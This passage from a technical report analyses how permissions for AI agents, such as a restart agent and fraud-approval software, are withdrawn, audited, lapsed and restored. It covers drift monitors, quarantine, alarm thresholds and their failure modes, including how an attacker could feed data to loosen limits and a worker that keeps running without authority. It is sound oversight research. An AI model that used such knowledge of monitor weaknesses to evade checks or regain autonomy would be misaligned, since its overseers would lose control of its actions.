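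A *state machine* is always in one of a few states and moves between them only under specified conditions. The restart license needs three states: automatic, approval required and suspended. The table gives one workable set of rules.

| Change | Trigger | Scope | Who may make it | Actions in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic to approval required | Alarm on failed requests, or evidence that over 2% of restarts are bad | Restarts of the affected service | Monitoring software or any engineer on call | A restart under way finishes, and queued restarts wait for approval |
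| Either state to suspended | Serious harm, such as lost data, or a broken approval queue | Every service that shares the suspected cause, up to the whole fleet | Monitoring software or any engineer on call | A restart under way finishes, and software cancels queued ones |
| Suspended to approval required | An engineer has found and fixed the cause | One service at a time | The person who granted the license | Nothing resumes, and the agent makes new proposals |
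| Approval required to automatic | Enough clean restarts under current conditions | One service at a time | The person who granted the license | Proposals already in the queue still need approval |

The scope of a demotion should match the suspected cause. If a database upgrade made restarts dangerous, only the services that use that database need demotion. If a supplier has replaced the model behind the agent, every license based on the old model is in doubt. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for AI agents in banks, would suspend an agent as soon as its supplier changes the model, though its software checks for a new version hourly for the riskiest agents and only weekly for the least risky.

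When one agent fails, the software blocks it and every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. In a simulation of 17 agents, one was forced to fail, and the software blocked six others and left ten running. This result follows from the definition of the rule, so the simulation confirms only that the code applies the rule correctly. A false alarm that quarantined the same agent would also stop all seven.

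Software can also withdraw permission for only part of an action class. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja let each script handle only a defined range of requests. To withdraw permission, the software narrows that range, and a reasoning model handles everything outside it. The equivalent for restarts would be to require approval only at peak load. The reasoning model handles unusual requests every day, so operators would probably notice if this fallback stopped working. However, when Weber and Taneja ran 42 tasks three times each with reasoning models, the answers differed between runs on 38% to 74% of tasks, depending on the model.

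Software should usually let a restart finish, because stopping halfway leaves the process down. For other actions, it matters whether they have already had an effect that nobody can undo. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, studies agents that save time by starting a step on a guessed input before the real input arrives. If the guess is wrong, the software has to discard the result and repeat the step. Fareed allows this only in three cases:

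- The step has no outside effects, as when it only reads data or generates text.
- Repeating the step with the right input overwrites the wrong result.
- Software holds the effect back until the input is confirmed, as with an unsent draft.

An agent that immediately sends an email or charges a card meets none of these conditions. When software withdraws a license, it can use the same test to identify which unfinished actions are safe to drop. For the rest, an engineer has to find out what has already happened.

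Jarmak describes a worker process that keeps running after it has lost its authority because it received no notice of the change. A version check at the last step, like the one Shajari proposes, would stop it, but a change that passes the check still has to go through the usual validation.

### Why software may withdraw but not restore

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) presents RiskGate, a design in which software can tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them. If the limits seem too strict, the software notifies a person. If it cannot tighten them any further, it stops the agent. Google also reports an automatic downgrade, which a later section describes.

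Marín and Chaudhary give two reasons for the asymmetry. A person can reverse a needless restriction, but nobody can undo a fraudulent payment that has settled. And if software could loosen limits in response to data, an attacker could feed it data to make it loosen them.

A metric can recover during a suspension because the action has stopped, so its recovery is not evidence that the action is safe again. Suppose a fault makes six more of the agent's 20 hourly restarts go bad, which raises failed requests from 1.00% to 1.30%. The three-deviation band raises an alarm after two hours on average, and software suspends the license. The bad restarts stop and the metric returns to 1.00%, but nobody has fixed the fault. If software restored the license after eight normal hours, the bad restarts would resume, and the cycle would cause about 29 extra bad restarts a day.

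A system that only tightens its limits has the opposite problem. Suppose each false alarm narrows the band by 10% and nobody widens it. The first false alarm comes after 370 hours on average, and the next four take 144, 66, 35 and 20 hours. After about 26 days and five false alarms, the band is so narrow that a false alarm comes every 13 hours on average. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their software cannot correct excessive restriction and that a person must.

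They also mention a slower method, in which software learns new alarm thresholds from past results. This weakens the claim that only people can loosen limits. The learning rule penalizes a needless block twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, although they argue elsewhere that missed fraud costs far more.

### When stopping does harm

Less autonomy is not safer if the action was preventing harm, so these arguments fail in that case. Suppose a failed process loses 20 requests for every minute it is down, and an engineer takes five minutes longer than the agent to restart it, which loses another 100 requests. Each bad restart loses 500. Even if engineers never make a bad restart, suspension reduces losses only when more than 20% of the agent's restarts are bad, which is ten times the 2% limit. The 2% limit makes sense only if bad restarts also do other damage, such as losing data.

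The fallback also gets worse in an outage. If a manual restart takes two minutes of work, 20 failures an hour keep one engineer busy for 40 minutes. A hundred failures an hour require more than three engineers, and processes wait much longer than five minutes. The metric is most likely to trigger an alarm in such an hour, because there are so many failures.

For an action like this, an alarm should narrow the agent's permission before revoking it entirely. The agent might be allowed to restart only one server at a time, or only while the other nine are healthy, until an engineer has reviewed the alarm. The license should also state in advance how much harm the fallback does, so that engineers can tell when suspending the permission would be an improvement.

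### The cost of false alarms

Suppose every alarm suspends the license for eight hours while engineers investigate. With one metric and a three-deviation band, the license is active for an average of 370 hours before a false alarm, or 98% of the time (370/378). False alarms cause about 23 suspensions a year. Engineers do 160 restarts by hand during each suspension, which takes about 120 hours a year in total.

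If 100 independent metrics can each suspend the license, the first false alarm comes after 4.2 hours on average, and the license is active only 35% of the time (4.2/12.2). Engineers spend about 3,800 hours a year on manual restarts, roughly two full-time jobs.

These figures also give *C*, the loss from a needless withdrawal. If each wait loses 100 requests, an eight-hour suspension loses about 16,000. If half of the agent's restarts had become bad, the suspension would avoid 80 bad restarts, or 40,000 lost requests, for a net saving (*H*) of 24,000. By the rule *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), suspension is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 40% chance of being real. With one real change a year, an alarm from a single band has about a 4% chance of being real, so it should prompt an investigation rather than a suspension.

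Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring *persistence*, meaning two readings in a row outside the band, or by requiring a second metric to be outside its band in the same hour. They can also use the cumulative sum (CUSUM) with the higher threshold calculated earlier for 100 metrics. The table compares these rules when one metric's mean rises and the other 99 means stay the same. The delay is the mean time until the changed metric contributes to an alarm, ignoring interruptions from false alarms.

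| Rule for suspending, with 100 metrics | Time active | Delay, rise of 1 standard deviation | Delay, rise of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric outside its band once | 35% | 44 hours | 2 hours |
| Any two metrics outside in the same hour | 80% | 8 days | 9 hours |
| Any metric outside twice in a row | 99% | 82 days | 6 hours |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 9.6 | 98% | 20 hours | 4 hours |

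The persistence rule almost eliminates false alarms, but with it the monitor almost never detects a small lasting rise. The CUSUM has nearly the same availability without this weakness. The table's results are based on independent hourly readings. If the metric updates only every two hours, the persistence rule filters out no false alarms.

Requiring a second metric works better for faults that affect many metrics. If ten metrics rise together by one standard deviation, it takes about 12 hours on average for two to be outside their bands in the same hour. But if a fault shows up in only one metric, the rule isn't triggered until another leaves its band by chance.

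Combining metrics into a weighted average can also hide a problem in one of them. Marín and Chaudhary work through an example in which a loan agent gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. The combined score would take another 1,219 decisions to reach zero, but the fairness measure would cross its limit after 181 more. In their example, the separate limit on fairness alone triggers the restriction.

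Faster reviews increase the time a license is active without delaying detection. If engineers cleared each false alarm in one hour instead of eight, the license with 100 single-reading bands would be active 81% of the time instead of 35%. But the engineers would have to clear about 1,700 false alarms a year.

### Two-stage alarms

Narayanan and Nagaraj use separate thresholds for reviewing an agent and for taking it out of service, arguing that a single threshold merges the two decisions. Their software converts each agent's written reasoning into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. It then measures how far the average vector for the last 100 runs is from the average for the runs that people validated. They acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so they treat a large distance as a reason for review,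 not as proof of a fault.

A distance above the threshold raises a *soft flag*, and the agent keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. A distance above 1.5 times the threshold raises a *hard flag* and quarantines the agent, which then has to pass the full set of validation tests again. An unresolved soft flag also leads to quarantine after two days for the riskiest agents, five for the middle group and 14 for the least risky.

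Over a two-day wait for review, the system would perform 960 restarts, including 96 bad ones if the bad rate has risen to 10%. A soft flag is safe only if the damage that could occur during the review is acceptable.

The threshold has to match the way the software measures distance in service. For the riskiest agents, the software compares an average of 500 validated runs with an average of 100 recent ones, so Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the validated runs. A common shortcut, splitting the validated runs into halves and measuring the distance between them, sets the threshold too low because an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100. In the simulation, the shortcut raised soft flags on about 90% of the riskiest agents when nothing had changed, instead of the intended 5%.

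With the corrected thresholds, all seven agents with planted drift received hard flags, and the ten unchanged agents received none. This is a weak test because the drifted agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times as far from their baselines as the threshold allowed, so almost any reasonable rule would have caught them. The simulation used synthetic vectors and a single random seed, and Narayanan and Nagaraj do not report a detection delay.

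It also produced no soft flags, so it never tested the review stage. At the intended false alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 10% for the three groups, ten unchanged agents would produce no flags 55% of the time, so seeing none is little evidence that the rates are correct.

For restarts, the second stage could be an audit in which an engineer checks the last 50 restarts after an alarm and suspends the license if at least two were bad. The audit leads to suspension 97% of the time if the true rate of bad restarts is 10% and all 50 came after the change, and 9% of the time if the rate is 1%. With one metric, the audit reduces needless suspensions from one every 15 days to about one every 170.

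With 100 metrics, the same procedure would require about 104,000 checks a year, or more than half of all restarts. A second stage reduces unnecessary downtime, but the first stage still has to produce few enough alarms for people to review.

### Hysteresis

A permission that depends on a single threshold can be repeatedly withdrawn and restored. If the share of failed requests settles at 1.30% and the threshold is also 1.30%, half the readings fall on each side, and the permission switches on or off every two hours on average. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using a stricter condition to restore the permission than to withdraw it.

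Suppose the license becomes eligible for restoration only after three readings in a row below 1.10%. That takes about ten years on average while the mean stays at 1.30%, and just over four hours once the mean returns to 1.00%. Because suspension itself can bring the metric back to normal, meeting this condition should start a review but not restore the license.

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) gives a general form of this rule. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in August 2026, not a standard. Under its "fast-down, slow-up" rule, a failed check immediately moves an action class one level toward human control. The class can move back one level only after its pass rate has stayed above a threshold for a set number of evaluations. Unlike RiskGate, the draft does not require a person to approve the return.

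The draft gives two different triggers for withdrawal, a single failure in one passage and a recent pass rate below a lower threshold in another. If 1% of restarts are bad, which is within the agreed limit, the single-failure rule demotes the agent every five hours on average. If the agent then needs 59 clean restarts in a row to regain permission, only 55% of restarts are automatic. A rule that waits for six failures in the last 50 restarts would almost never demote this agent, because the chance of that many failures in any given 50 is only about 1 in 90,000.

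Zagarella justifies the asymmetry by arguing that missing a safety problem does serious harm, while temporary extra checks are a modest burden. This argument is good for payments but weaker for restarts during an outage. The draft also treats every result in a damaged log as a failure. This prevents an attacker from gaining autonomy by altering the log, but a storage fault could demote a safe agent.

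### What has evidence behind it

In Fareed's design, an agent that loses permission to start a step early waits for the real input, so withdrawing permission does little harm. The software starts a step early only if the expected value of the time saved exceeds the expected loss from a wrong guess by a chosen margin. If guesses become less accurate, this rule eventually removes the permission without a separate alarm.

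However, this can be slow. After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, a running estimate that weights all trials equally falls below 50% only after 801 failures in a row. This delay is a good reason for Fareed to add a kill switch that responds to drift, but the paper's five synthetic tests do not cover the switch.

Weber and Taneja likewise propose withdrawing a script's permission when its guard detects an unsuitable request, when its results keep diverging from the reasoning model's, or when a drift detector finds a change in how often the guard fires. A person can also withdraw it at any time. They measured other parts of the system, not these withdrawal rules.

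| Design | What researchers tested or calculated | What they only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | One simulation of blocking and hard flags | Human review of soft flags, and reinstatement |
| Fareed | Synthetic tests of when to start a step early | The kill switch for drift |
| Weber and Taneja | Measurements of consistency, cost and guard errors | Automatic withdrawal of a script's permission |
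| Marín and Chaudhary | Two worked examples with assumed numbers | The whole system's performance in service |
| Zagarella | None reported | The fast-down, slow-up rule |

None of these tests compares the harm a withdrawal rule prevents with the harm it causes. A useful simulation would include real and false alarms, a fallback that makes its own mistakes, and engineers who take longer to respond when alarms are frequent.

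### How many clean trials justify reinstatement

Before restoring a license, the operator needs evidence that the failure rate is below the limit. If the true failure rate is ε and trials are independent, the chance that *N* trials all succeed is (1 − ε)ᴺ. If all *N* succeed, the operator can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The number of clean trials needed for a limit of ε at 95% confidence is therefore

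*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticize the common practice of granting autonomy after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials leave failure rates of up to 25.9% possible at 95% confidence, so they are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next action fails is lower than that bound, at 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

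Their system restarts the count after every rejection. The last column shows the average number of approvals this takes if the true failure rate equals the limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 restarts an hour | Mean approvals with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5 hours | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 hours | 3,807 |

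Resetting the count after a failure undermines the 95% confidence because the agent can keep trying until it passes. An agent with a 2% failure rate has only a 5% chance of completing a single series of 149 without a failure, but with unlimited attempts it would pass after about two days on average. An agent with a 5% failure rate would pass after about 87 days. The operator should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance or use a test that accounts for repeated attempts.

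The bets described in the section on mathematical limits provide such a test. Here the software bets against the claim that at least 2% of restarts are bad. It starts with one dollar and multiplies its money by 1.0102 after each good restart and by 0.5 after each bad one. If the money reaches 20 dollars, the operator can reject the claim at 95% confidence. If every restart is good, this takes 296 restarts, or about 15 hours. Each bad restart means about 68 more good ones are needed, so a failure delays reinstatement, but the earlier good restarts still count.

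The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but restarts in the same hour share the same load and the same database. In the extreme case where all restarts in an hour succeed or fail together, 140 clean restarts over seven hours count as only seven independent trials, and the failure rate could still be as high as 35%. The operator would then need 149 clean hours, or about six days, to establish the 2% limit.

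For milder correlation, Marín and Chaudhary use a standard adjustment that divides the sample size by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighboring outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, the operator needs about three times as many trials, or 447 instead of 149. The trials should also cover busy periods, since 149 clean restarts on a quiet Sunday are weak evidence that restarts are safe on a busy Monday morning.

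Human approval adds another bias. Taneja and Weber point out that a clean record under review may reflect the reviewer's skill rather than the agent's. Counting every rejection as a failure removes part of this bias, but some remains when a reviewer quietly corrects proposals before approving them. In their other paper, Weber and Taneja also monitor the reviewers. If reviewers approve changes within seconds, never open the evidence, and reject nothing for three months, the system stops considering new scripts for unsupervised use.

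The operator can reduce the remaining bias by restoring the license in stages. After the agent has passed while under review, it could carry out a random 10% of restarts without approval while engineers check every outcome. At two such restarts an hour, 149 would take about three days. Jarmak also recommends widening authority one step at a time within an action class.

Even a well-supported limit on the failure rate applies to each action separately. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure, and the restart agent performs that many in about two days. Similarly, if an operator tests 100 licenses whose true failure rates are exactly at the limit, about five will pass by chance.

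Taneja and Weber require human approval for some actions, such as deployments and changes to access rights, however many clean trials they have had, because a good record does not make them reversible. For other actions, the evidence may take too long to collect. An action that runs once a week would need eleven and a half years to produce 598 clean trials. The oldest trials would by then have been run under very different conditions, which is one reason to let licenses expire with age.

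## Permissions that lapse without fresh evidence: tests on past data

Under the rules in the previous section, a license stays in force until something triggers its withdrawal, so the agent keeps acting if the monitor misses a harmful change. A license can instead lapse unless recent audits support it. A missed change can then do harm only until the last audits become too old, but a safe action also loses its permission if nobody has audited it recently.

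### Counting the age of the evidence against the limit

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) applies this idea to payment fraud. A model gives each transaction a score between 0 and 1. The software approves transactions that score at or below a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to an analyst. Approving and blocking have separate error limits because letting a fraud through and turning away an honest customer do different kinds of harm. In most of Deng's tests, at most 2% of approved transactions may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of blocked ones may be legitimate.

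The evidence comes from randomized audits. The software selects each transaction for audit with a fixed probability, such as 10%, and later records whether each selected transaction was fraudulent. Auditing a transaction in the review region adds no work, because an analyst handles it anyway, but auditing one that the software would have approved requires an extra review.

For each possible threshold, the software may act alone only if

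*U* + *L* × mean age of the audits ≤ α

Here α is the limit and *U* is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the audits. *L* is the *drift allowance*, the largest daily rise in the error rate that the operator is willing to assume. The software uses the highest approval threshold and the lowest blocking threshold that pass, and analysts handle the rest. As the evidence ages, the license therefore usually shrinks to the safest scores before it lapses.

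To calculate *U* from *k* errors in *n* audits, the software finds the highest error rate *p* that satisfies

*n* × kl(*k*/*n* ‖ *p*) ≤ ln(1/δ)

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for yes-or-no outcomes and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With no errors, *U* is 1 − δ^(1/*n*), which is the clean-trial bound used earlier for reinstatement. The number of clean audits needed is therefore

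*n* = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up

where ρ is the part of the limit that the age of the evidence uses up. With a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the operator needs 299 clean audits if there is no drift allowance. If the audits are ten days old on average and the allowance is 0.02 percentage points a day, ρ is 0.2 points and the number rises to 373. At 40 days, ρ is 0.8 points and the operator needs 1,497. From 50 days on, no number of audits is enough.

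These figures apply to a single test, but Deng tests up to 40 thresholds for each action in every period and limits the chance of ever authorizing an unsafe one. With 40 thresholds and an overall limit of 5%, each test in the first period gets a δ of 0.038%, which raises the number of clean audits required from 299 to 784. Later tests get a smaller δ, because the chances have to add up to at most 5% over unlimited time. By the 112th period, 1,723 clean audits are required, so the license becomes harder to renew even if nothing changes.

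One of Deng's decision records shows the rule applied on the first test day of a set of online payments. By then, 6,643 audits of transactions scoring 0.0373 or less had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on that rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve these transactions if no drift allowance was added. It approved 2,777 that day. Analysts audited 308 of those and decided another 490 transactions themselves. The fraud rate among the approved transactions turned out to be 1.48%.

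The audits behind that decision were 15.2 days old on average. If the allowance had been more than 0.006 points a day, the total would have exceeded 2% and the software would have had to fall back on a lower threshold.

### Why delayed labels cannot establish the current risk

The drift allowance is an assumption, and Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The proof covers any rule that approves some transactions today, even if it uses all the scores so far, all the audit selections and all the labels that have arrived. Today's labels have not arrived, so the rule has the same information, and makes the same decision, whether none of the approved transactions are fraudulent or all of them are. Its error rate could therefore be 100%, so it cannot guarantee any lower limit.

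This argument has the same form as the earlier one about two runs with identical records, but a fuller record would not help here because the missing information does not exist yet. Faster labels would not remove the problem either, since nobody knows the outcome of an action before it happens. They help only if the operator also assumes a limit on how fast the risk can change.

A stable score distribution does not provide that limit. Suppose 1% of approved transactions are fraudulent, and then criminals learn to imitate ordinary small purchases, which the model scores as safe. The fraud rate among approved transactions could rise to 3% while the share of transactions at each score stayed the same. This is a concept shift, which the label-free tests described earlier cannot detect either.

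The proof covers the worst case, in which risk can jump from 0% to 100% between periods. It does not show how useful old labels are when risk changes more slowly. For that case, Deng assumes that the current risk is at most the average risk in the audited period plus *L* times the mean age of the audits. If this is true, the probability that the rule ever authorizes an action whose risk is above the limit is at most the chosen level. The guarantee also requires random audits with a constant probability, a fixed model, and an evidence window that the operator chooses without looking at the errors.

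If the allowance for drift is too small, the risk can exceed the limit by at most the shortfall times the mean age of the audits. For example, with an allowance of 0.02 points a day, a true drift of 0.05 points a day and audits that are ten days old on average, the risk can exceed the limit by at most 0.3 points.

But an allowance that is too small can make unsafe authorizations common. Deng simulated actions whose risk was 5% above the limit (for example, a 2.1% risk against a 2% limit). With the correct allowance, the rule wrongly authorized them at most 4.1% of the time. With half that allowance, this rose to as much as 60.6%, and with no allowance, to almost 100%. An allowance 1.5 times the correct size almost eliminated wrong authorizations, but it also reduced how often the rule authorized safe actions from 29.5% to 1.2%.

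### How much old evidence to use

Older audits make the sample larger, which lowers *U*, but they also raise the mean age. Suppose engineers audit 5% of restarts, or 24 a day, and need a day to reach each verdict. The limit is 2%, the drift allowance is 0.05 points a day, and no audit has found a bad restart. For a single test at 95% confidence, the totals are:

| Audits used | Number of audits | Upper bound | Allowance for age | Total |
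|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 5 days | 120 | 2.47% | 0.15% | 2.62% |
| Past 7 days | 168 | 1.77% | 0.20% | 1.97% |
| Past 21 days | 504 | 0.59% | 0.55% | 1.14% |
| Past 49 days | 1,176 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1.50% |
| Past 79 days | 1,896 | 0.16% | 2.00% | 2.16% |

About three weeks is best. If the engineers then stopped auditing, the total would rise by 0.05 points a day, and the license would lapse on the 18th day without any alarm.

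But the table shows a best case, because even a safe agent makes some mistakes. If 0.5% of restarts are bad, 504 audits find 2.5 of them on average, and two are enough to push the total past 2%. A license well within its limit would fail this test about 72% of the time. If the engineers audited 20% of restarts (96 a day) instead, the same license would pass about 98% of the time.

More auditing also takes more of the time that automation was meant to save. Deng compared audit rates on the online payments, with labels arriving after three days. Analysts had to review 27.0% of transactions at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. The lowest rate produced too little evidence to automate as much as at higher rates, and at the highest rates audits made up most of the work.

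### Replays on three sets of transactions

Deng replayed the rule on online payments (the IEEE-CIS dataset), two days of European card payments (ULB) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). For each dataset, Deng trained a scoring model once on the earliest data, set candidate thresholds on later data, and tested the rule on the final part. The test periods were days for the online payments, hours for the card payments and the dataset's own time steps for Bitcoin, with audit rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The public data contain no audits, so Deng simulated them by drawing random samples and hiding each label for three periods.

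The table gives averages over ten random draws of audits, with no drift allowance. The fixed policy, included for comparison, takes its thresholds from earlier audits and never changes them.

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved transactions | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Automated, Deng's rule | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Automated, fixed policy | 81.9% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
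| Reviewed by people, Deng's rule | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Reviewed by people, fixed policy | 26.3% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Fraud among approved, Deng's rule | 1.39% | 0.014% | 1.93% |
| Fraud among approved, fixed policy | 1.30% | 0.018% | 1.99% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated transactions.

The fixed policy stayed within its limit on average in all three datasets and needed fewer reviews in two of them. The replays therefore show how requiring fresh evidence affects the number of reviews, but they include no case in which relying on an old license would have caused serious harm. In the Bitcoin data, the observed error rate exceeded its limit in about a fifth of the periods under either policy. Some of these excesses may be due to chance, since the error rate in a single period can exceed the limit even when the underlying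 risk does not.

Results also varied widely around the averages. For the card payments, the automated share ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which transactions the audits selected. In more than 5% of the hours tested, people had to review every transaction. An organization that relies on lapsing licenses needs enough staff for such hours, or a fallback that lets decisions wait.

Longer label delays made authorization harder. At a 10% audit rate on the card payments, the share of certificates that the evidence could support fell from 25.4% with immediate labels to 12.1% with a three-hour delay and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay. When Deng replaced the scoring model with a simpler logistic model, automation fell to 35.6%, 52.7% and 36.4% in the three datasets, because the simpler model was worse at separating out risky transactions.

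The limit applies to the number of frauds, not their value. Among the approved card payments, the fraudulent share of the money was 3.2 times the fraudulent share of the transactions. In the Bitcoin data, the first share was about 4% of the second. Deng's guarantee does not cover value, so an operator who cares mainly about money would need a separate limit on it.

### The effect of the drift allowance

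A small drift allowance removed much of the automation. The table gives the allowance per period as a percentage of the error limit, so 1% means 0.02 percentage points a day for the online payments.

| Drift allowance per period | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the limit | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
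| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a period is a day in one dataset and an hour in another. The relevant quantity within each dataset is the allowance multiplied by the age of the evidence. With an allowance of 2.5% a day, the age of the audits used up an average of 37% of the limit for online payments, and the observed fraud rate was already close to what remained.

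Deng expected an allowance of 10% per period to end automation in a fourth dataset as well, but the software still automated 99.2% of that dataset's synthetic bank account applications. The evidence was only one period old, so its age used up little of the 2% limit. The limit was also easy to meet, because only 1.3% of the applications in the test months were fraudulent and approving all of them would have met it. No single percentage therefore works as a stopping point for every dataset.

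Deng tried to set the allowance from past data by calculating, for each approval region, the largest rise from one period to the next that the earlier audits could not rule out. The median result was 7.94 times the error limit for online payments, 15.77 times for card payments and 13.63 times for Bitcoin. For online payments, that is a rise of almost 16 percentage points a day, about 160 times the allowance of 0.1 points at which all automation had stopped.

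Deng attributes these figures to missing audits and wide confidence intervals, not to extreme drift. Restarts would have the same problem. If 96 audits in a day find no bad restarts, the true rate could still be as high as 3.1%, so a comparison with the previous day cannot rule out a rise of three points. Past audits can help in choosing values to try, but in these datasets they were far too sparse to justify a particular one.

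### Renewing a license after a change

An operator who knows that conditions have changed can use new audits to establish whether the action is still safe, without having to estimate the drift. Ma and Zhao (2026) tested this approach in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* on *surrogate models*, which predict the results of expensive experiments so that researchers can choose which ones to run.

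The license lets a surrogate choose the best of 100 candidate designs, on the promise that its choice will reach a stated minimum value. To audit each license, Ma and Zhao ran 120 trials. In each trial, they drew 100 candidates, let the surrogate choose one, and measured its true value. A choice below the promised minimum was a violation, and a license counted as valid if at most 20% of its choices were violations.

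The designs were 15,625 small neural networks whose accuracy after training is already known, so Ma and Zhao could check every choice. They first licensed surrogates for designs that classify one collection of images. All 12 licenses held, with violation rates of 3% to 10%. They then switched to two harder collections and renewed the licenses with 120 new measurements each. All 24 renewed licenses held, with violation rates of 6% to 13%.

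In another test, the task stayed the same but the mix of candidates shifted toward weak designs. Ma and Zhao measured the shift by *total variation*, the largest change in the probability of any group of designs. Violations under the old licenses first exceeded 20% at a total variation of about 0.2. After renewal, all 48 licenses were within the ceiling again.

A theoretical bound on how far a license can deteriorate multiplies the total variation by the number of candidates, here 100, so a total variation of 0.03 gives 3, or 300%. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the bound is uninformative at that level of drift. An operator who relied on it would withdraw the license at a small fraction of the drift that did harm in the experiment. Waiting until the total variation reaches 0.2 is not a safe rule either, because that figure comes from one benchmark and one direction of drift. In live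 operation, the operator usually cannot measure the total variation at all.

The 48 renewals are good evidence that the procedure works on this benchmark, but they are not 48 independent deployments. The true values were also available immediately from a table. If labels took several weeks to arrive, the operator would have to let the old license lapse or continue it on old evidence while waiting.

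Ma and Zhao also show that audits have to sample the choices the software actually makes. They compared their licenses with a standard method that used the same number of measurements on randomly chosen designs. The standard method's promised minimum held for random designs but failed for up to 99% of the surrogate's choices, because a surrogate tends to choose designs whose value it overestimates. Ma and Zhao's licenses, which were based on the surrogate's actual choices, failed at most 15% of the time. The randomized audit of restarts described earlier samples actual choices too, because engineers sample only restarts that the agent carried out.

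A license should also apply to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. Two surrogates built by the same method overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random designs. When each chose from 1,000 candidates, one never chose a badly overestimated design and the other always did. So if a supplier retrains the model behind an agent, similar results on random cases don't justify keeping the old license.

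### Two formulas for how long a license stays good

If nobody knows when conditions will change, the operator has to choose a renewal date in advance. Two papers give formulas for choosing it, and both divide the tolerable deterioration by an assumed drift rate.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. If the calibration error changes by at most λ per unit of time and the operator can tolerate a change of δ, a successful check expires after

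*t* = δ/λ

Wang calls this the *verification half-life*, although drift may use up the whole tolerance in that time, not just half. For medical AI, Wang assumes a tolerance of 0.02 and a drift of 0.01 a month, which gives two months. For financial trading, a tolerance of 0.01 and a drift of 0.1 a week give 17 hours. The period is 15 days for autonomous driving and six months for content moderation. All four periods depend on drift rates that Wang assumed for illustration, not on measurements from those fields.

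Frequent renewal can require an impractical number of labels. If the model's error rate is ε, Wang's formula for the labels needed per unit of time is *K*ελ/δ⁴, where *K* limits how sharply the calibration error can vary with confidence. With *K* = 1 and an error rate of 5%, the medical example needs about 3,100 labels a month and the trading example needs 500,000 a week. Halving the tolerance δ multiplies the requirement by 16.

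Calibration also differs from error rate. A restart agent that is 99% confident and right 97% of the time is only slightly miscalibrated, but it may breach a 2% limit on bad restarts. The half-life formula can apply to an error rate, but Wang's label requirement cannot, because calibration is harder to estimate than an error rate.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the quality of an automated workflow instead. The *autonomy time* is how long the workflow can run on average before its quality falls below the required level:

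autonomy time = (quality ceiling − required quality − complexity cost) / drift rate

The quality ceiling is the best quality a workflow can achieve, and the complexity cost is the quality it loses when its steps vary from one task to the next. Azevedo's example is a reconstructed software-delivery workflow with a ceiling of 0.86, a required quality of 0.75 and a complexity cost of 0.046. This leaves a buffer of 0.064, so with a drift of 0.012 per time unit, the workflow can run for 5.3 time units before the buffer is used up.

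In simulations, doubling the drift roughly halved the autonomy time, as the formula predicts, but the formula overestimated the simulated times by about 20%. The simulations used the same assumptions as the formula, so they test the calculation but not the formula's accuracy in service.

Azevedo recommends a human review at least once per autonomy time, but once is not often enough for a licensed action whose quality must stay above the required level. In Azevedo's model, quality fluctuates at random around a steady decline, and a few long runs raise the mean, so more than half of all runs would fall below the required quality before the review.

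The table shows how the examples depend on the drift rate.

| Example | Room for drift | Assumed drift rate | Time until renewal | Time if drift is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI, Wang | 0.02 | 0.01 a month | 2 months | 20 days |
| Financial trading, Wang | 0.01 | 0.1 a week | 17 hours | 6 hours |
| Software delivery, Azevedo | 0.064 | 0.012 per time unit | 5.3 units | 1.8 units |

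Deng's rule depends on the drift rate in the same way, since the evidence can reach a mean age of (α − *U*)/*L*. But it also includes sampling error through *U*. The other two formulas treat the starting quality as known, so they would give the same renewal date to a license based on 200 audits as to one based on 20,000.

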